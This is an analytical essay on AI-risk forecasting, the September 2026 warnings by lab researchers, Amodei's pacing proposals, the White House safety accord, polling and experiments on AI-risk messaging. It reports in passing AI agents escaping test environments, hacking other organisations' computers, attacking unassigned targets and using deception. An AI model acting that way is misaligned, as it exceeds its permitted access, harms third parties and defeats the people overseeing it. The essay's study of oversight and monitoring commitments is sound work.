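The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated the speed of progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Someone who believed them and allowed for a delay would have made better predictions than someone who dismissed them as salesmen. They still have a motive to exaggerate, but over these 18 months that was a poor reason to assume they were wrong.

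*AI 2027* somewhat overestimated the pace of events but underestimated revenue. In August 2026, the team behind it estimated that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario gave the leading company annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. If METR is right, the team was also wrong to adopt later dates after GPT-5, and Krishnan's claim of a disproof was a larger error than the forecasts he was criticising.

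None of these results tests the prediction that AI will kill people. The capability forecasts are about how soon AI will surpass experts, while a catastrophe also requires that such an AI has harmful aims, or serves someone who does, and that nobody can stop it. If a person thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, she puts the overall risk at 5%. If rapid progress raises her first figure to 90%, the overall risk rises to 9%. She then has good reason to worry more, although the progress is not evidence for or against the 10% figure.

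Lifland and colleagues would answer that speed affects the second figure too, because faster progress leaves researchers less time to work out how to control such systems. They also say companies are not on track to do so. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of present models indicates the way far more powerful ones would treat people, and neither faster progress nor higher test scores can settle that question.

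In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones describes this as an outlier even among people who fear extinction, most of whom expect such risks to be a few years away. If neither has happened by May 2027, critics will be able to cite the warning but not to say how badly it failed, because "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

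## The warnings of September 2026 and the White House accord

Two months before Christiano's warning, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views within days. Three weeks after he resigned, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, and Trump ordered the federal government to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". By early December, Congress had not passed a law in response.

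### From the July letter to Amodei's essay

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

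The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready if a slowdown becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passed on a count suggesting that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

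Coxon resigned on 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing to build AI that improves itself, and that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed and wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

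Coxon had made two claims that need different evidence. The first was that his colleagues were frightened. He was well placed to know, and two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account. The second was that their fear was justified, but building AI models doesn't give anyone a way to measure the chance of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", but that is also an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

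Hubinger had at least presented the figure as his own view and mentioned the missing plan, so it was honest alarm rather than hype. Some coverage dropped the qualification. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report, reports him as saying simply that there was a more than 10% chance. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told the news agency AFP that such percentages were "absolutely unscientific", according to Gulf News. No experiment supports Abbass's own assurance that the situation is still controllable, either.

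Anthropic's chief executive published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. In January he had proposed starting with transparency laws, which Transformer had criticized as too modest for the danger he described. He now asked for more, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in OpenAI's summer incident, a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

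His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

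Amodei thought the pause that thousands of people had called for in 2023 would have been pointless, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He added that slowing down did not mean ceasing to train models.

His rivals quickly agreed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse but would not address Amodei's worry about what happens inside the companies.

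### How Washington responded

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's resignation. He was already working on an AI bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The warning did not produce a deal, and in mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had united behind a plan and that Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

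Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, they announced their bill on 3 September, so Coxon's resignation five days later cannot have prompted it. They presented the bill on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it.

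The bill would also ban systems that show early signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers had already observed models deceiving people in tests, so the bill, read literally, might outlaw products that millions of people use. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaigner, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

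Trump rejected the warnings. When reporters asked him on 11 September whether the risk of extinction concerned him, he said that it didn't, but that losing the AI race did. On social media he called the issue a "hoax", and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the next day that fears of human extinction were overstated. He thought that companies could slow down voluntarily, but that a moratorium would hand America's lead to China. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, disputed the word "hoax" but also wanted the industry to lead.

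The argument about China is separate from the claim that the danger is imaginary. Amodei accepts much of the argument about China, and he opposes stopping because he fears authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first. He disagrees with Trump about how much America could slow down and still stay ahead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance.

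### Why this warning spread

People with better credentials than Coxon had been giving the same warning for years. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI a year later, complaining in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which drew about a million views. Lichtenberg (2026) collected these numbers for Fortune in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and asked why Coxon had drawn a so much larger audience.

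A view is one appearance of a post on a screen, so 100 million views means far fewer than 100 million people. The Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) says that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which probably confuses views with people. Still, Coxon got roughly 16 times as many views as Leike and 100 times as many as Sharma.

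Lichtenberg's main explanation is that by September many Americans were already at odds with the AI industry over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. People who live near them complain about noise, water use and electricity bills. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google. Polls show opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. By September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby, making them less popular than nuclear power stations. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

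This helps explain why politicians in both parties saw an advantage in listening. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the July letter also came after opinion had turned, had far more senior signatories and produced no comparable reaction. The letter called for "technical and governance tools", whereas Coxon said plainly that people might die, and gave up his job to say it. His colleagues then publicly confirmed what he had said about them. All of this happened within two days, so it is hard to tell how much each part mattered.

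Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge a claim's plausibility partly by how often they come across it. When a few people repeat it, others find it more believable and repeat it too, which makes it more believable still. The process works the same way for true and false claims. Which post starts a cascade may depend on chance factors, such as the hour it was posted or which well-known account shared it first.

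People in a cascade mistakenly count repetitions as separate pieces of evidence. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 10 on a claim, a probability of about 9%, and thinks that each informed person who endorses it should double the odds. Three people who reached their views independently would raise the odds to 8 to 10, or 44%. If two of them are only repeating the third, the odds should double just once, to 2 to 10, or 17%. A reader who counts all three would be far too confident, even if she believed nothing false about the people she listens to.

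Hubinger, Marks and Benton had their own knowledge of Anthropic, so they were not just repeating Coxon. But they were colleagues who had read the same research and discussed the same worries, so their opinions on extinction were not independent. Coxon's warning had a hundred times as many views on X as Sharma's, but that did not make it more likely to be true.

### The charge that doom is marketing

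Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and many people thought that this explained the warnings. Laid out in steps, their argument runs:

1. AI companies need enormous sums of money, and a public share offering is a way to raise it.
2. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, so warnings make investors willing to pay more.
3. The companies' leaders and staff issue warnings for that reason.
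4. The warnings are therefore exaggerated, and governments should discount them.

Nobody disputes that the companies need money. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). GZERO Media adds a second motive, which is that companies were struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough to compete, and a general agreement to slow down would have eased that pressure.

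It is less clear that fear raises a share price. The prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but American companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly because investors can sue over concealed risks. The passage is therefore poor evidence of either salesmanship or sincerity. Warnings can also put customers off and bring regulation, which lowers profits.

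The claim about motives is the weakest part of the argument, at least as applied to the staff. Coxon resigned, as Hinton, Leike and Sharma had before him, and Hinton left more than three years before the planned share offerings. Former employees may keep shares and so still have a financial interest, but someone trying to promote a company is unlikely to attack it in public. GZERO Media itself concedes that the executives have "some legitimate concern" and suggests that they may exaggerate without realising it.

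Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better argument about Amodei, which holds even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A limit on everyone tends to preserve the existing order, which suits whoever is in front. Amodei's own essay supports this reading, since he writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Karpf thinks the AI industry should not police itself, but he does not conclude that the danger is false.

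Rules that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Amodei asked governments to require outside evaluators at every leading company, and promised to admit them to Anthropic whether or not anyone else followed. Their reports could embarrass Anthropic, but that would hurt it much less than falling behind, which it had already refused to risk. Earlier in 2026, it removed from its safety policy a pledge to stop developing models if it could not control their risks, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would take over the industry.

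OpenAI's record is just as mixed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said in July that OpenAI's security incident had forced it to pause training. In August the company halted the training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. Altman also postponed the public offering until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", while the company sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the incident. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) had reported in March that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the donors who had put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation.

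The conduct of both companies fits people who believe the danger is real but will accept only limited losses because of it. Marketing alone does not explain a halt in training the most valuable models, even for two weeks, and a company that put safety above everything else would not have dropped its pledge or ignored its staff. Critics are right to distrust the companies' promises, but the companies' behaviour does not show that the danger is invented.

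Prospect objects instead to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. It argues that Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and has come to believe it. On this view, Coxon and Hubinger can be entirely sincere and still be spreading hype. The linguist Emily Bender complained that interviewers listened wide-eyed to industry insiders and treated critics as a token opposition. Her complaint about the coverage is fair, since people who study regulation, security or earlier technological scares had as much to contribute as people who train models. That is a reason to interview more people, but it doesn't show that the insiders were wrong.

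### What the polls found

Pollsters were in the field within a week of Coxon's resignation. The table sets three September polls beside one from the previous year:

| Poll | Dates and sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025; 1,770 American adults | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults online | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity |
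| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 adults online | 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026; 1,202 adults | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival |

The Politico figures come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the Quinnipiac sample comes from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, and the 2025 result comes from SmarterArticles.

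In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, but that does not mean three quarters of Americans expect AI to kill them. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% can reasonably be "somewhat concerned". In Politico's poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate risk. The first two groups add up to 37%, and the total passes half only when the third is included.

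SmarterArticles concluded, on thin evidence, that the week of warnings had moved opinion. The rise from 53% in 2025 to 63% in 2026 compares answers to different questions, and a "moderate risk" is easier to agree with than a disaster that is "somewhat likely". Reuters/Ipsos did repeat a question about whether AI was having a negative effect on society, and the share who agreed rose from 36% in August to 39%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference may be due to chance.

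Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers the most useful comparison because it repeated a question from March. In March, 55% of a sample of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the warnings, 53% did. The question was about daily life, not extinction, so fear of extinction could have grown without changing the result. But the public was already worried before the warnings, and these polls do not show that the warnings increased that worry.

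Opinions about what to do also varied with the options pollsters offered. Politico's poll described two, and 48% preferred a pause while 31% preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Sanders–Casar pause therefore had real support, but less than milder measures did.

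Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm by themselves. People chose human misuse by 52% to 33%. Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about extinction, likewise told AFP that misuse was the greater risk over the next year or two.

Most awkwardly for the industry, 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Yet most shared the fear that several of those leaders had expressed. Distrust may make the warning easier to believe, since people who think badly of a company readily accept that its product is dangerous. That would also help to explain the success of Coxon, who was leaving. Many people separate a leader's sincerity from his fitness to be in charge, since about half of those in Politico's poll thought that the AI leaders who issued warnings really believed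 them. The distrust also shows in the 86% who supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

Polls cannot show which words changed anybody's mind. Researchers need experiments for that, and some have since tested messages about the summer's incidents.

### Super Intelligence

Speaker Johnson had said in mid-September that he and Trump were "summoning" the heads of the AI companies, who came to the White House on 29 September. That day, the government adopted the term preferred by those who had issued the warnings, and the companies promised to regulate themselves.

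Trump complained to the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that agencies do not have to revise existing regulations or contracts. The change was meant to improve the public's poor opinion of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which printed the full text.

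The order gives the new term exactly the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, so even an ordinary spam filter presumably counts as superintelligence. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. In the meantime the order makes serious discussion harder, because under its definition a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI. The people who warn about superintelligence mean AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and the Sanders–Casar bill would ban something like that.

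The 2023 declaration from the Bletchley summit avoided the word, so its arrival in official language looks like a success for the people who had used it. But the order describes a technology with limitless opportunities and doesn't mention the other half of their claim, that people might lose control of it. The 2007 congressional paper on nanotechnology did much the same when it accepted the singularity and dismissed grey goo.

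The accord has more substance. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk for his company xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
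2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

The clause about hacking is the best clue to what prompted the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed and could hardly deny. The accord's wording follows these incidents much more closely than it follows Hubinger's estimate, although the warnings probably helped persuade the executives to take part.

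The accord creates no legal duty or penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or standard testing method, so two companies could keep their promise while checking very different things. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility thanks to the president.

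It is easier to judge the accord beside the other proposals of that month:

| | Amodei's essay | Sanders–Casar bill | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Agreed limits, first among companies in democracies | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until rules exist | No limit |
| Outside checks | Evaluators working inside each company | Government approval before release | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company |
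| Force | One promise by Anthropic, otherwise proposals | Binding if Congress passed it | Voluntary |

The accord adopted the least burdensome part of Amodei's plan and left out the slowdown that gave his essay its title. It goes further than SB 53 by promising outside audits, which California's legislature had removed from that bill. But SB 53's weaker duties are law, while companies can drop the accord's commitments without penalty. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, had warned that rules built around a "future fantasy" would neglect the technology people already use. The accord's four layers partly support his warning, since none of them concerns jobs, discrimination or data centres. But the danger the accord describes most precisely, a model breaking into other people's computers, is real.

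The warnings may also have helped with a small diplomatic step. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in the last week of September, and the White House moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be useful in an emergency, but much less than the agreement on inspections and safety standards that Representative Ro Khanna had called for that week.

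### From the midterms to December

The House of Representatives was in recess until November, and Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November without a federal law on the dangers that Coxon and Amodei had described. Several bills were pending, but none had enough support in September to pass. One, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety plans and would block state laws on AI development for three years. Another would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. A third, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks including loss of control.

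The claims became bolder after an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly for humanity's future. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improved itself without constraint. He rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that companies need only make it safe.

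Wang thought that models no longer lacked intelligence, only specialised knowledge, practical connections to other systems and experiments. The need for experiments is a bigger concession than he suggests, because economists who study the intelligence explosion regard slow and expensive experiments as one of the main things that could prevent it. Wang also praised Zuckerberg's call for companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of for AI that improves itself. The proposal would reduce the danger Wang described, but it would also suit Meta, whose business is consumer products.

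Musk went further the same day, writing "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcoming his readers to the singularity, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. If he was right, the singularity fell within the period that Vinge had named in 1993. But a great proof shows only that AI can surpass people in mathematics, and Musk did not say how anyone could tell that the singularity had begun or that superintelligence had arrived. In the accord he had signed eight weeks earlier, "superintelligence" could mean any AI.

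In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic. He also outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The speed limits go well beyond the accord. He still considered a complete stop neither possible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

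Amodei also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes that its rivals will copy its safety practices, which works best if it is in the lead, but leading also pushes them to move faster. On 2 December thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that this was a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's practices are still badly inadequate and a company can set an example from second place. Amodei had described his five principles as an early outline, and Congress had not yet made them law.

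## Experiments on how the public responds to AI warnings

Researchers can test whether a warning changes people's minds by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing the groups' answers. Several teams have tested AI warnings this way, and their results seem to conflict. Reading about extinction made people more worried in some studies, but in others the extinction message ranked last among the messages tested.

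The findings conflict largely because the teams measured different things. A person may believe that AI could kill everyone, worry about it, support a law to prevent it, or act by signing a petition or going to a meeting. A message can change one of these without changing the others.

### Extinction and present harms

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement feared that it would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings have this effect on readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

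Headlines warning of an AI catastrophe made people more afraid of one but no less concerned about AI's present harms. Even after reading them, people worried much more about biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity, according to *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, an announcement by the University of Zurich, which employs the researchers.

This is good evidence that the warnings did not dull the public's concern about bias or misinformation. But the critics worried mostly about officials, who cannot take on a new subject as easily as a reader takes on a new worry. Reading a few headlines is also different from being exposed to years of news coverage in which editors keep choosing one subject over another. The experiments therefore cannot settle whether talk of extinction narrowed the agenda at Bletchley Park.

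### Which warnings make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions about them. Each question showed four random messages, and respondents chose the most and least compelling. A message's score depends on how often people made each choice, and a score of zero means they chose it as most and least compelling equally often.

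Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Some message has to come last in a ranking like this, even if every message works. Suppose that 40% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 35% after reading about extinction. Most people might still call the jobs message more compelling, and extinction would rank last even though over a third of its readers would sign. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so they could not measure how much effect any message had. They also recorded what people found compelling, not what they did. In their focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs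 rarely connected the problem with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to engage the public on AI's risks. Their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The team takes the danger of extinction seriously, so it had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects in a survey earlier in 2025, so the foundation was partly checking its own advice.

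Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the weak result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers took these ideas from work on other subjects and concede that nobody has shown directly that these ideas explain reactions to AI.

The team discusses a counterexample in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although it dealt with mass death. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, the main obstacle for warnings about AI is that nothing like the predicted disaster has happened before, and fear of death matters less.

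Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, used a different method and also found that extinction ranked at the bottom. In a preregistered 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults, it tested 11 arguments about AI, on subjects from surveillance to biased algorithms. In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the lab reports that environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower.

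The lab used an index to report how willing people were to act after reading about each harm. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Since the best message scored exactly 100, the index probably measures the others against it. The scores do not show what percentage of readers were willing to act or how many extra signatures a campaign could expect. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the total does not show which message led people to sign.

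The lab also found that anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety were. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of arguments, because the researchers controlled what people read but not how they felt. People who get angry easily may also be more willing to sign petitions about anything.

Late in 2025, the lab's director asked donors on the fundraising site Manifund for $52,747 to test messages of this kind (Nadel, 2025, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*), and had raised nothing by early December. The lab's general funders over the previous year, listed with the request, included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. A group funded by climate donors has some interest in finding that environmental messages work best. Registering the plan in advance limits how much that interest could have shaped the analysis.

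Job losses ranked first in the American study but well behind the leader in the British one. This may be partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not offer a message about the environment. Job losses may also be a more pressing worry in the United States. The low ranking of extinction is a more reliable result, because two teams found it in different countries using different methods.

Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, helps to explain why a message can rank last and still have an effect. Researchers compared people who read frightening, hopeful or mixed messages about the catastrophic risks of AI with a control group. All three messages raised people's estimate of the risk and their support for regulation. The frightening message raised the estimate most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful message raised support for regulation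 most, because it also made people more confident that regulation would work. Both made people more likely to want to learn more about the subject and discuss it. These were survey answers, so they don't show how many readers would have acted.

The advantage of hope makes sense, because someone who is terrified but thinks nothing can help has little reason to back a law. A warning that ends with "we have no plan" may be honest, as Evan Hubinger's was in September 2026, but this evidence suggests it would do more to convince people of the danger than to win support for any particular rule.

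Messages can raise support for a policy while making people less likely to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested rival political stories about what AI and automation will do to the economy, with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. The stories shifted people's policy views in the expected direction, but they made people less likely to engage with petitions on Change.org and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. The study did not test warnings of extinction. Its result weakens the case for reading the American ranking as advice to campaign on jobs, because that ranking is based on what people said would move them, whereas this experiment measured their behavior.

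### What makes a warning believable

If the lack of any precedent is the main obstacle, a real incident should help. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. The opinion research firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to record their moment-by-moment reactions as they listen to a script.

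The July script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's summer incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The account included how OpenAI's model escaped and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The script's warnings about future dangers no longer struck them as scaremongering.

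The conservatives' reaction in July resembles Vice President Vance's suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation, and suggests that the famous signatures on the extinction statement may have done little to persuade much of the American public.

However, Engagious also made other changes in the August script. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The incident, either of these changes, or differences between the groups could have improved the result. Engagious did not report how many people took part or who paid for the work. Randomly assigning people to hear about either the executives or the incident, with everything else the same, would give a much firmer answer.

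A persuasive incident can also lead people to believe more than it shows, because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). The escape showed that an AI model could break into other people's computers. It is some evidence that companies struggle to control their models, but much weaker evidence that a future model could kill everyone. A speaker who moves from the first claim to the second without saying so may persuade an audience of more than the evidence supports.

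Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, and its exaggerated promises did no better in these groups. Participants did not believe its claims about miraculous improvements in health, food production and the economy.

An hour of argument can also change minds, at least for a while. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

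The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
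| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One further person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The experts' fall comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance.

People who choose to attend a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical, and their average estimate before it began was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Soares, the speaker, was also an author of the paper. The study had no comparison group, and people who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous.

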